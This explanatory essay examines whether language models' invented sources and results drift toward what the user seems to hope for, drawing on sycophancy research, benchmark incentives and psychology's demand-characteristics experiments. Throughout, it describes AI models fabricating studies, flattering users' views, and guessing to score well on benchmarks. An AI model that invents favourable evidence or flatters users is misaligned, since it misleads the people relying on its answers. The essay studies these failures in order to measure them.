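# Do Helpfulness Pressures Shape Fabrications Toward What the User Seems to Want?

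## The question and the rival explanations

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes make things up, which researchers call hallucination. One kind of hallucination is fabrication, in which a model presents something as a fact, a source or a result although nothing in its training or the conversation supports it. Invented references are a familiar example. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for studies showing that a certain herbal supplement improves sleep. The chatbot describes a nonexistent randomised trial of 84 adults, with authors, a journal and a year, in which people who took the supplement fell asleep sooner.

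The invented trial of 84 adults is about the right supplement, is the kind of thing the user asked for, and has the result the user seemed to hope for. Training may explain the favourable result, because developers shape chatbots partly by rewarding replies that people prefer, and people may prefer good news. If so, the chatbot behaved like a research subject who works out what the experimenter hopes to find and then supplies it. Psychologists call the cues that reveal the experimenter's hope demand characteristics. But at least three other explanations could each account for the same trial.

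### From next-token prediction to a chatbot

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it and repeats. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model on an enormous body of text until its probabilities match what people wrote as closely as possible. The result is a base model, which continues documents and has not been trained to please anyone. Given the supplement question, a base model may continue with an answer, or with three more questions like those on a health forum.

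*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes two further stages that usually follow. In supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning, the model learns from curated pairs of a request and a response. In preference training, it learns from pairs of replies, one of which a judge preferred to the other. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the chatbot toward replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same sort of comparisons without a separate reward model.

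A model is sycophantic when it matches a user's stated or inferred views or wishes at the expense of accuracy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts, 94.3% of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, though they differed a good deal over which behaviours qualify. Ye and colleagues treat it as a pattern in a model's outputs and assume no intention behind it, which seems the right way to treat fabrication too. The most studied pattern, covered in 44 of the 70 papers, is a model dropping a correct answer in favour of the user's mistake. In the supplement case, though, the model may have had no correct answer to drop. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, list source fabrication and "sycophancy hallucination" as separate entries in a taxonomy of hallucinations. A fabricated trial that fits the user's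 hope would belong under both.

### Topical, answer and directional fit

Query-fitting is a name for any shaping of invented content by the request. It covers three things:

- Topical fit: the invention is about the subject the user asked about.
- Answer fit: the model supplies the kind of thing requested instead of saying that it has none.
- Directional fit: the invention favours the result the user appears to hope for, and would change sides if the user's hope did.

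An invention can be on topic and of the requested kind without leaning toward what the user seems to want. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The replies contained three different titles, each plausible for a computer scientist, and three different years, all wrong. Nothing in the question suggested that the user hoped for one title over another.

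A research subject who shows directional fit changes their answers to match what the experimenter seems to expect. If the experimenter seems to expect a pill to cause drowsiness, the subject reports drowsiness; if the experimenter seems to expect alertness, the same subject reports feeling alert. This change reveals the influence of the experimenter's hope, which the other two kinds of behavior don't show. A subject who talks about the pill when asked about it is cooperating in the ordinary way, and one who fills in every box on the form, even those that should say "don't know", is being obliging without favoring either answer.

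By this standard, the supplement request as first worded cannot show directional fit. The user asked for studies *showing that it improves sleep*, and a trial with a negative result would not have met that request, so the favourable result is already part of answer fit. In a cleaner version, the user asks what trials have found about the supplement and sleep, and expresses a hope elsewhere in the message. For example, one user might mention having bought a year's supply and hope that it works, while another might mention a brother who keeps recommending it and hope that it doesn't.

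### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that the model has no trial to report, and the most likely text after a request for trials is a description of one. Kalai and colleagues prove that well-trained base models will produce errors of this sort even if every statement in the training text is true, because some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training and testing often reward guessing over admitting ignorance, which helps the errors persist. On this explanation, the direction of an invented trial's result depends on what such texts usually look like. If most published supplement trials report a benefit, most invented ones will too, whether the user is hopeful or sceptical.

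The user's words are themselves part of the text the model continues. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) placed single sentences before multiple-choice questions that the models could already answer correctly. A sentence that only noted that a wrong option was on the list pushed the models toward that option, with between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. So a user who writes "works" may get more "works" back for reasons unrelated to what the user hopes to hear. Training text also contains many conversations in which people oblige one another, and a base model can reproduce this behaviour as plausible text. Behaviour alone therefore makes it hard to distinguish text continuation from learned accommodation. Comparing training stages helps, since preference training cannot be the cause of something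 a base model already does.

A different explanation is that the model treats the user's wording as evidence about the world. Someone who believes that a supplement works may have heard that it does, so leaning slightly toward their view can be reasonable. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) argue that a rational agent should count a user's opinion as evidence, so a shift toward it is not automatically sycophancy. If so, opinions from people other than the user should also move the model, and reliable speakers should move it more. A stated belief should also move it more than a wish, since "I've read that it works" is weak evidence and "I've already paid for it" is almost none.

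Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found much of this pattern in four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. They took questions that the models answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong answer. The claim moved the models far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when the user made it, and the effect grew with the source's stated record of accuracy. Instructions saying that the user would see the answer had little effect compared with instructions saying that only a private grader would. These results count against the idea that models defer mainly to win approval, but they don't rule it out, because an unsupported claim from the user still moved the models more than the same claim from a neutral third party. Atwell and colleagues propose measuring this extra effect by comparing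 a model's estimates with no opinion in the prompt, with a third party's opinion, and with the user's own.

Learned accommodation, a tendency acquired in training to produce what suits the user, would account for the remainder. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) reports that people are more likely to prefer a response that matches the user's views, and that both people and reward models sometimes choose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), sycophancy increases if sycophantic replies are over-represented among the high-reward replies that the model could already produce before preference training. If this explanation is right, the user's bare wish should shift the invented results for the supplement even though it carries no information, somebody else's wish should shift them less, and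 the effect should grow over the course of training.

Studies disagree about when in training sycophancy grows. Yang and colleagues tested three families of open models on three sycophancy benchmarks, for nine comparisons in all. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), however, reports that sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the preference stage of OLMo 3. Yang and colleagues also tested that family and saw rises of only two to four points. The results evidently depend a great deal on the choice of test, and none of these tests scored invented studies. Accommodation might come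 from the example conversations in fine-tuning as well as from preferences, and a test that lumps the two stages together would miss this.

The remaining explanation is indifference to truth. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true, and Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, apply the notion to language models. They borrow a distinction between soft bullshit, which is only indifferent to truth, and hard bullshit, which also misleads the audience about the speaker's aims. Their Bullshit Index is 1 minus the size of the correlation between the probability a model assigns to a statement being true and whether the model then asserts it. An index near 0 means that the model's claims depend closely on its own estimates. A model that systematically asserted the opposite of its estimates would also score near 0, because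 a liar's claims still depend on what the liar believes. An index near 1 means that the model's claims have little correlation with its estimates.

Indifference alone could explain why a model describes a trial it has no grounds for, but not why the trial succeeds. A bias toward success would have to come from something else, such as the usual run of published trials, the user's words or a learned tendency to accommodate. Indifference could strengthen the effect of any of these, so it is more a background condition than a rival explanation. The exception is hard bullshit, which by definition involves a hidden aim, such as satisfying the user. It does predict a bias, and in this respect it is difficult to distinguish from learned accommodation.

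### A measure of directional fit

Let A be the claim that the supplement improves sleep. Directional fit is then a difference between two shares:

directional fit = (share of inventions supporting A when the user hopes for A) − (share of inventions supporting A when the user hopes for not-A)

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the invented trials support the supplement when the user hopes it works, and 30% do when the user hopes it doesn't. Directional fit is the difference, 50 percentage points. If the share is 80% in both cases, directional fit is zero, because the model's inventions favor supplements regardless of what the user hopes. A negative value would mean that the inventions tend to contradict what the user hopes.

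The most similar published measure is the sycophancy score in *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026). *SWAY* compares how often a model gives a certain answer when a sentence nudges it toward that answer and when a matching sentence nudges it away. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of these two rates, whereas the measure above is the difference between them. With the illustrative 80% and 30%, the score is about 0.43, and it would be the same for 8% and 3%, a gap of only five points. For invented studies, the difference seems easier to interpret.

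A neutral condition, in which the user expresses no hope, helps measure each hope's effect separately. If 60% of inventions support the supplement there, the hopeful user adds 20 points and the sceptical one removes 30. The two shifts need not be equal. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, gave models forced choices with no cue, with a cue toward one option and with a matched cue toward the other. On two of their three benchmarks, about 40% of the conditions that looked balanced without a cue were easier to push one way than the other. On a task about whom to save from death, 17.7% of the statistically significant effects went against the cue. A study that compared only one hope with a neutral prompt would give a misleading picture of either pattern.

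The shares also leave out how often the model invents trials. If a hundred hopeful users get 90 invented trials, 72 of them favourable, and a hundred sceptical users get 20, 6 of them favourable, directional fit is still 50 points. But much of the accommodation then comes from when the model abstains, that is, declines to answer or admits that it has no study to offer. Evaluators therefore need to report the rate of invention alongside directional fit. They also need to check whether each study exists, because selecting real trials to suit the user is a different fault from fabrication.

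Both hopes should also come with the same kind of request. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measured how far 18 models' expressed support for a claim moves with the user's apparent stance. A score of 20 means that the support moves about a fifth as far as the stance does. Every model scored higher when the user assigned a task than when the user discussed the claim, and Claude Fable 5 went from essentially zero in discussion to 19 on tasks. Asking for a list of studies is closer to assigning a task, so a reassuring result from conversation may not apply to it.

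### The ideal test and its nearest relatives

The ideal test would vary three things: the model's knowledge of the subject, the user's hope, and the stage of training. The questions might concern a supplement on which the model consistently gives the same correct answer, an obscure supplement on which its answers vary, and a made-up one. The user would hope for A, hope for not-A, or express no hope. The base, fine-tuned and preference-trained models would all descend from the same weights, making 27 combinations in total. A shift toward the hoped-for answer that already appears in the base model points away from preference training as the cause, and one that persists where the model has a settled answer is hard to attribute to ignorance. Separate runs in which the user states a belief instead of a wish, or reports a stranger's wish, would help to distinguish treating the user's words as evidence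 from accommodating the user.

Crossing the factors matters because each can disguise another. Yao and colleagues point out that a prompt changes a model's answer only when its push exceeds the lead that answer already had. In the models they studied, training after the base stage multiplied that lead by about two to twenty. The models with this further training therefore changed their answers less often on a single prompt, although the same sentence pushed them no less. When a model has no settled answer, there is hardly any lead to overcome, so a slight push might decide the result of a trial it invents. This last point extends findings on multiple-choice questions to free text, and it may not hold.

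No single study found so far applies the whole design to invented content. Liang and colleagues vary the training stage and what the assistant knows in a simulated shop. The assistant's information shows that a product has the feature the shopper wants, shows that it doesn't, or leaves this unknown. When this was unknown, the share of replies claiming the product had the feature rose from 20.9% before RLHF to 84.5% after it. But the shopper always wants the feature, so a model that had learned to say yes about every product would produce the same figures as one that says what the shopper hopes to hear.

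Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, do reverse the direction of the pressure. They asked for reports on four patterns of statistical results, with instructions that included looking for reasons to believe the finding and looking for reasons to discredit it. They did not vary the stage of training, and an instruction to argue one side is much blunter than a user's hope for a particular answer. Still, one of their results shows that errors made under pressure do not necessarily go in the direction of the pressure. When the instruction was to look for significance in a study too small to be conclusive, all 30 reports misstated what the data could support, but most did so by declaring a clean null result, which is not what the user seemed to want.

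Yao and colleagues come nearest to testing this. They study 13 model checkpoints, from base models to released chatbots, and measure how firmly each model holds each answer. Their bank of sentences includes "For reasons of my own, I'm really hoping the answer is" followed by either the right option or a wrong one, and a version in which a professor has the same hope. However, the models choose among lettered options that the researchers supply, and the researchers measure only a single token, so the models have no chance to invent something like a trial of 84 adults.

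## How research subjects respond to what they think is wanted

Psychologists have worried for more than sixty years that people in experiments supply the results the experimenter hopes for. They now have estimates of how large the effect is, and they can measure it by stating opposite hopes to different groups, much as the measure of directional fit requires.

### The good subject

The best-known statement of the worry came out of research on hypnosis. Martin Orne, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, wanted to test whether a hypnotist has more control over people than an ordinary experimenter. He needed a task that unhypnotized people would refuse or soon abandon, but he reports in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962) that he failed to find one.

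In one pilot study, each subject received about 2,000 sheets of random digits and instructions to add every adjacent pair, a total of 224 sums per sheet. The experimenter took the subject's watch, promised to return eventually, and gave up after five and a half hours. A second version made the work pointless. After finishing each sheet, the subject drew a card from a pile, and every card had instructions to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next one. Subjects still worked for hours with little sign of hostility. Afterwards they explained the task as an endurance test or something similar.

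Orne calls this work highly informal, and each group had three or four subjects. It also shows obedience to instructions, which is closer to answer fit than to directional fit, because someone who tears up sums on request has no result to favour.

Orne uses subjects' motives to explain how their obedience can bias an experiment. Volunteers tend to respect science and want their participation to be useful, which it will be only if the experiment works. So they try to be a "good subject", one whose behaviour confirms the hypothesis. Part of Orne's evidence is that subjects often ask at the end, "Did I ruin the experiment?" Since experimenters rarely announce the hypothesis, a good subject has to work it out, and Orne defines demand characteristics as "the totality of cues which convey an experimental hypothesis to the subject". These cues can include campus rumours, the recruitment notice,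 the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. For example, anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment can guess that the researchers expect a change.

Orne thought that good subjects mostly play the role without being aware of it, rather than lying, and that the most powerful cues work without being obvious. When the experimenter's wishes become too plain, subjects may try so hard to be honest that they bias the result the other way. Orne only suspected this last effect, but it matters for the later evidence because nearly all of it comes from experiments that state the hypothesis outright.

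A study by Orne and Karl Scheibe comes closer to showing biased results. Other researchers had reported striking mental effects from sensory deprivation, in which people are shut away from light and sound. Orne and Scheibe kept the trappings of such experiments but left out the deprivation. Their subjects sat for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. One group first signed alarming release forms and had a red panic button within reach. The other group, of ten people, had no button and was told they were controls. Both groups took a battery of tests before and after. On 13 of 14 measures, the groups differed in the direction expected if the first had been deprived, and six of those differences were statistically significant at a lenient 10% level. A test on all the measures combined gave p = 0.001. The study was small, but the groups differed in almost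 nothing except what they believed about the experiment.

### Finding out what subjects think is wanted

Researchers who suspect such an effect need to know what their subjects thought the hypothesis was. Orne (1969), in *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls*, describes three ways to find out. Orne calls them quasi-controls because participants are asked to reason about the experiment, unlike those in an ordinary control group.

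The simplest way to find out whether subjects guessed the hypothesis is to interview them afterwards, but what Orne calls a "pact of ignorance" can make their answers unreliable. Subjects suspect that their data won't be used if they admit to having seen through the experiment, and the experimenter would rather not have to replace them. Corneille and Lush, in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, cite a 2008 experiment by Nichols and Maner in which participants heard the hypothesis at the start and none admitted to knowing it at the end.

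In what Orne calls a non-experiment, people hear what the subjects would go through and then produce data as if they had gone through it. For a drug study, they would see the pill, hear the instructions and fill in the rating scales without taking it. In 1967 the psychologist Daryl Bem did something similar with well-known experiments on attitude change, whose results were supposed to defy common sense. People who had only heard the experiments described gave answers that closely resembled those of the original subjects.

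In hypnosis research, some subjects, called simulators, pretend to be hypnotised. The experimenter doesn't know in advance which subjects are pretending and usually can't tell.

If quasi-controls behave like real subjects, that shows only that the real subjects could have guessed what was wanted, not that the guess drove their behaviour. A drug may really cause the drowsiness that everybody expects of it. A mismatch is more informative, because something besides guesswork probably affected the real subjects. The same caution would apply to asking a chatbot which result a user seems to hope for. A correct reply would show that the chatbot could infer the hope from the message, but not that the hope affected a trial it invented. A wrong reply wouldn't rule out an effect, if Orne is right that dimly perceived cues can be the strongest.

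### Subjects who do not help

Besides good subjects, psychologists describe faithful subjects, who follow the instructions and try not to act on any suspicion about the hypothesis. Apprehensive subjects care more about how they come across. Orne noted in a 1969 chapter that people who feel they are being evaluated try to look good, whether or not that supports the hypothesis. Negative subjects do the opposite of what they think the experimenter wants.

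Corneille and Lush organise such cases into three levels, the first two of which are knowledge and motivation. A subject may be right about the hypothesis, wrong about it, or have no idea of one, and may want to comply or resist. A helpful subject who has guessed wrong may therefore spoil the experiment, and a hostile subject who has the hypothesis backwards may confirm it.

The third level is the strategy a subject uses. Corneille and Lush distinguish between faking a response, deliberately imagining the experience, and what they call phenomenological control. In phenomenological control, a person unknowingly produces a real experience to fit an expectation, as people do under hypnotic suggestion. One of their examples is a 1966 study in which participants had to say whether samples of distilled water contained salt. Many reported tasting salt, and in later interviews about 30% said they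 would testify to it at a murder trial.

For a language model, the first level becomes whether the prompt reveals what the user hopes for, and the second is whether the output moves toward or away from that hope. The third level is about subjective experience, which has no obvious counterpart in an invented trial.

### How large the effect is

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 effects from 52 studies in which researchers gave subjects explicit cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues moved responses toward the hypothesis by g = 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). The statistic g is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, which describe how much individuals differ. Men's heights have a standard deviation of about seven centimetres, so a g of 0.21 would be a height difference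 of about one and a half centimetres. A difference that small would be hard to notice between two men, but it could easily create a false finding in a large experiment.

The confidence interval describes only the average effect. The true effect in a new, similar experiment could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.46, a moderate shift against the hypothesis, to 0.89, a large shift toward it. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread reported in the meta-analysis, roughly a quarter of them go against the hypothesis. The effect of explicit cues therefore seems to vary between experiments, and the average is a poor predictor of the effect in any one of them.

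Some large studies have found no evidence that subjects change their answers to suit the researchers. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 online respondents and told a random portion of them what the researchers expected. One experiment tested whether people prefer news from outlets friendly to their own party. Some respondents read that the researchers expected this preference, and others read that they expected the reverse, on the grounds that people like to think of themselves as open-minded. Mummolo and Peterson then compared the effect of an outlet's reputation in each group with its effect among respondents who had read neither. They found no sign, in this experiment or the others, that respondents who knew the hypothesis helped to confirm it.

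The researchers then offered some respondents a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, the bonus increased one experiment's effect by 14 percentage points and another's by five, though the second increase was of borderline statistical significance. The bonus made no detectable difference in samples from a commercial survey company or when the researchers pooled all the experiments with bonuses.

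In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025), Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe three preregistered experiments with 2,254 participants in all. Participants divided money with a stranger, judged a moral dilemma, or did an exercise meant to change their attitudes toward a social group. Reading the hypothesis changed what they believed the study was about but had no detectable effect on their behaviour, judgments or attitudes.

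Mummolo and Peterson themselves raise the obvious objection that people who take surveys for small payments don't read them carefully. About a third of respondents who were given no information could pick the right hypothesis from a list, and in the first two surveys, stating it explicitly raised that share by only 10 to 22 percentage points. If a statement informs only 20 more people in every hundred, and only those 20 respond to it, the average shift across all respondents will be a fifth of theirs and easy to miss.

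The objection is stronger for some samples than for others. On Mechanical Turk, workers were evidently able to support a hypothesis when a bonus gave them a reason to, but the same information without the bonus did not change their responses. That looks more like indifference than inattention, although the bonus may also have made them read more carefully. In the survey company's samples, far fewer people took in the hypothesis, and inattention could explain the whole result. In the three experiments by Woodley and colleagues, beliefs shifted on average, so at least some participants had read the message.

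### Pushing in both directions

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, don't try to hide the hypothesis or to guess what subjects make of it. They tell some participants that the researchers want more of a behaviour and others that they want less, and then measure the gap. Across seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants and eleven tasks, they used two strengths of these demand treatments. The weak version stated an expectation: "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will" give more, or less, than usual. The strong version asked for help: "You will do us a favor if you" give more, or less.

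The weak treatments opened an average gap of 0.13 standard deviations, and in most tasks it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The strong ones opened an average gap of about 0.6. Some of the averages that de Quidt and colleagues report, converted into everyday units, are these:

| Task | Researchers expect less / more | Less / more would be a favour |
|---|---|---|
| Cents given to a stranger, out of 100 | 32 / 38 | 25 / 43 |
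| Heads reported from 10 coin flips | 5.3 / 5.4 | 5.1 / 6.1 |
| Points for pressing keys, without pay | 1,370 / 1,320 | 1,020 / 1,620 |
| Points for pressing keys, with pay | 1,880 / 1,940 | 1,800 / 1,970 |

The two figures in each pair are bounds on what people would do if they weren't trying to please anyone. In the first task, the dictator game, each participant decides how much of a dollar to give to a stranger. In the experiment with the strong treatments, participants who received no message about what the researchers wanted gave 28 cents. That figure might already be too high, since participants may infer from the game itself that researchers hope to see generosity. But a direct request to give less should more than cancel the effect of that inference, and a direct request to give more should outweigh any hint that they should give less. The amount people would give without trying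 to please anyone therefore lies between 25 and 43 cents.

If a is the undistorted behaviour, and a⁻ and a⁺ are the averages under the two opposed messages, then a⁻ ≤ a ≤ a⁺. This assumes that people on average go along with the request, and that the explicit message is at least as strong as any hints already in the experiment. De Quidt and colleagues tested the first assumption by having about 1,000 people do a task twice, the second time with a strong request. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't change and 5% did the opposite. The second assumption can't be tested directly, because nobody can observe behaviour free of all hints.

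The method also bounds the difference between two conditions, which is what most experiments try to measure. De Quidt and colleagues estimated that pay raised key-pressing scores by 541 points, before any allowance for demand. For the lower bound, they compared paid people who were told that working less would be a favour with unpaid people who were told the same about working harder. The paid group still scored 177 points more. Reversing the two requests gives an upper bound of 949 points. So pay increases effort even on very pessimistic assumptions about people's wish to please. The weak messages give much narrower bounds, from 530 to 588 points.

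Behind the method is a simple model of a person choosing an action a, such as how hard to work:

U(a) = v(a) + φ · a · E[h]

Here v(a) is what the person gets from the action itself, φ is how much they care about pleasing the experimenter, and E[h] is their belief about what the experimenter wants, from −1 (certainly less) to 1 (certainly more). Demand has no effect if the person doesn't care (φ = 0) or has no idea what is wanted (E[h] = 0). These two conditions correspond to the motivation and knowledge levels in Corneille and Lush. For the key-pressing task, de Quidt and colleagues estimate that being certain the experimenter wanted hard work was worth about as much to participants as a 20% raise on their pay of one cent per 100 points.

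The model also implies that demand should matter more when little else is at stake. This resembles the suggestion that slight pressure may decide a language model's answer when it has no settled one. Consistent with the implication, the strong requests changed unpaid key-pressing about three and a half times as much as paid key-pressing. However, the weak messages did not produce this pattern, and in other tasks people responded about equally to demand whether the money was real or hypothetical.

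These experiments also provide some evidence on inattention. In a sample chosen to represent the US population, about 65% of participants failed an attention check, and those who passed responded significantly more to the demand treatments. In the working-paper version, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) also found that the strong requests produced a gap of about one standard deviation among people who could say afterwards what the researchers had wanted. They had not planned this analysis, and people who had gone along with a request may have been more likely to remember it, so the figure may be too high. Still, the result suggests that averages from inattentive samples understate how strongly attentive people would respond.

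Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) found that subjects responded very little to what researchers seemed to want, in a laboratory as well as on two online platforms, so inattention online doesn't fully explain the weak response. They also asked whether a dishonest researcher could manufacture a finding by making strong and opposite requests to the two groups being compared. The requests never eliminated or reversed a real difference between the groups, but in the larger online samples they sometimes produced an apparent difference where there should have been none.

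### Where the analogy with language models breaks down

If language models behaved like these participants, a user's stated hope would shift the models' fabrications slightly toward what the user wanted, an outright request would shift them a good deal more, and some models would shift away from what the user wanted. These predictions are reasonable to test, but we can't use the human figures to estimate the size of the effect in a model, because most chatbots, unlike research subjects, have been through preference training, which rewards answers that people approve of.

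The closest human equivalent to a model trained on human preferences may be a Mechanical Turk worker, who depends on good ratings to keep getting work. De Quidt and colleagues admitted only workers with approval ratings above 95%, who responded to experimenter demand about as much as the representative sample did. But they had earned those ratings for acceptable work of many kinds, and seldom for telling a researcher what the researcher hoped to hear. Preference training can reward a model directly for giving good news, if raters prefer it.

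Research subjects also mostly change what they actually do, whereas a chatbot that invents a favourable trial changes only its description of the world. Someone who gives a stranger 43 cents or presses keys faster to please a researcher has really done so. De Quidt and colleagues' closest task to fabrication is the coin flip, in which participants report a fact that the researchers can't check. Honest reports would average five heads in ten flips. When the researchers only said which way they expected the reports to go, the averages were 5.3 and 5.4, a difference well within chance. When they asked for more or fewer heads as a favour, the averages were 6.1 and 5.1. So people will misreport a fact for a researcher who asks them to, but there is little sign that they do it for one who only states an expectation. Participants also earned ten cents for each head they reported, which gave them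 a separate reason to exaggerate. And they knew how their coins had landed, while a model with no trial to report has no true result to misreport.

The method of opposed demand treatments can be applied to language models more easily than the numerical results can. When de Quidt and colleagues gave the same people a task twice, the first choice could have influenced the second. A researcher can present opposite hopes to the same model in separate conversations, with nothing carried over between them, or tell it which experiment it is in and which result the experimenter wants. In the earlier supplement illustration, the share of favourable trials the model would invent regardless of anyone's hopes would lie between the sceptical users' 30% and the hopeful users' 80%. This assumes that the model tends to go along with stated hopes and that an ordinary request hints no more strongly at the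 wanted answer than these explicit statements do. A request for studies "showing that it improves sleep" might well break the second assumption.

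## How training could bend invented content

Any tendency a language model has to oblige its users must come from its training. Research on hallucination mostly explains why a model invents a trial when it has none to report, and research on sycophancy explains why the invented result might suit the user. A short calculation shows how hallucination and sycophancy could strengthen each other.

### Why models guess

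The proof by Kalai and colleagues that base models make errors compares writing statements with judging them. The judging task is to sort a set of statements, half true and half false. Any language model can do this by accepting the statements to which it assigns a probability above some cut-off and rejecting the rest. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate when writing is at least roughly twice its error rate when sorting. If somebody's birthday never appears in the training text, the model can sort claims about it no better than chance, so it will misjudge half of them and nearly every date it writes will be wrong.

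The proof assumes the model is roughly calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. Pretraining encourages this. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would never make an error, but it would match the training text very poorly. Later training can move a model toward such answers, and Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

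Finished chatbots still make up answers. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude an investment fund and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None mentioned the Production Guild of Great Britain or admitted to not knowing.

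Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined in 2025, nine worked this way and the tenth gave at most partial credit for admitting ignorance. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of those answers wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

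Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" scores zero. If p is the chance that an answer is right, then

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and the expected score is p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3. (The 2025 preprint prints this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.)

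| Chance of being right | Score for answering, no penalty | Score for answering, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −2.20 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer has no penalty, even a guess with a 20% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining, which earns zero. With a penalty of 3 points, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. Giving 0.75 points for "I don't know" and nothing for an error creates the same incentive. As this confidence threshold approaches 1, the penalty needed to enforce it grows without limit. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) uses this to connect ordinary machine learning, where the threshold is zero, with a kind of learning in which a program may decline to answer but must never be wrong.

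Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in each question. They gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with credit for abstaining equivalent to wrong-answer penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

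Real users seldom announce a penalty for errors. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) therefore applies an undisclosed penalty of 4, equivalent to a threshold of 80%, to products that look up documents before answering. This measures how readily the products abstain by default, which is closer to what the person asking about a supplement would encounter.

The evidence that grading *causes* the guessing is less direct. The experiment with four models changed their instructions but not their training, so it shows that the models are overconfident under a stated rule, but not why. The causal claim rests on the reasonable argument that developers choose data, methods and models partly by their test scores. A direct test would train two copies of a model under different scoring rules and count how often each invents content.

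Even if the argument is entirely right, it explains why an invented answer fits the question, but not why it would lean toward what the user wants. The scoring rule takes into account the chance of being correct but not the user's wishes, so the best guess is the same for hopeful and sceptical users. Guessing does give a model room to accommodate the user, though, because a model that invents a trial instead of saying "I don't know" must also invent a result.

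### What raters reward

Preference training is more likely to give invented content a direction, because people comparing replies may prefer some for reasons other than accuracy. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic looked for such reasons in 15,000 pairs of replies from the company's data on helpfulness. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or less assertive, and a statistical model used these labels to predict which reply people had preferred. The statistical model was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

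Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most influential features, though not always the top one. Being truthful also helped. No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so, all else being equal, a reply that agreed with the user would win at most about 56 comparisons in 100 instead of 50.

The researchers also collected 266 misconceptions and wrote replies to a user who believed each one. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored the agreeing replies because each was the best of 4,096 attempts and the bare corrections gave no explanation. The agreeing reply usually scored lower than a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored higher 45% of the time.

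Crowd workers, who had no internet access, also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to somebody else, so their errors probably came more from the difficulty of spotting a well-written falsehood than from a liking for agreement. Similarly, a rater who can't check whether a trial exists may well prefer an invented one to an honest "I don't know of any".

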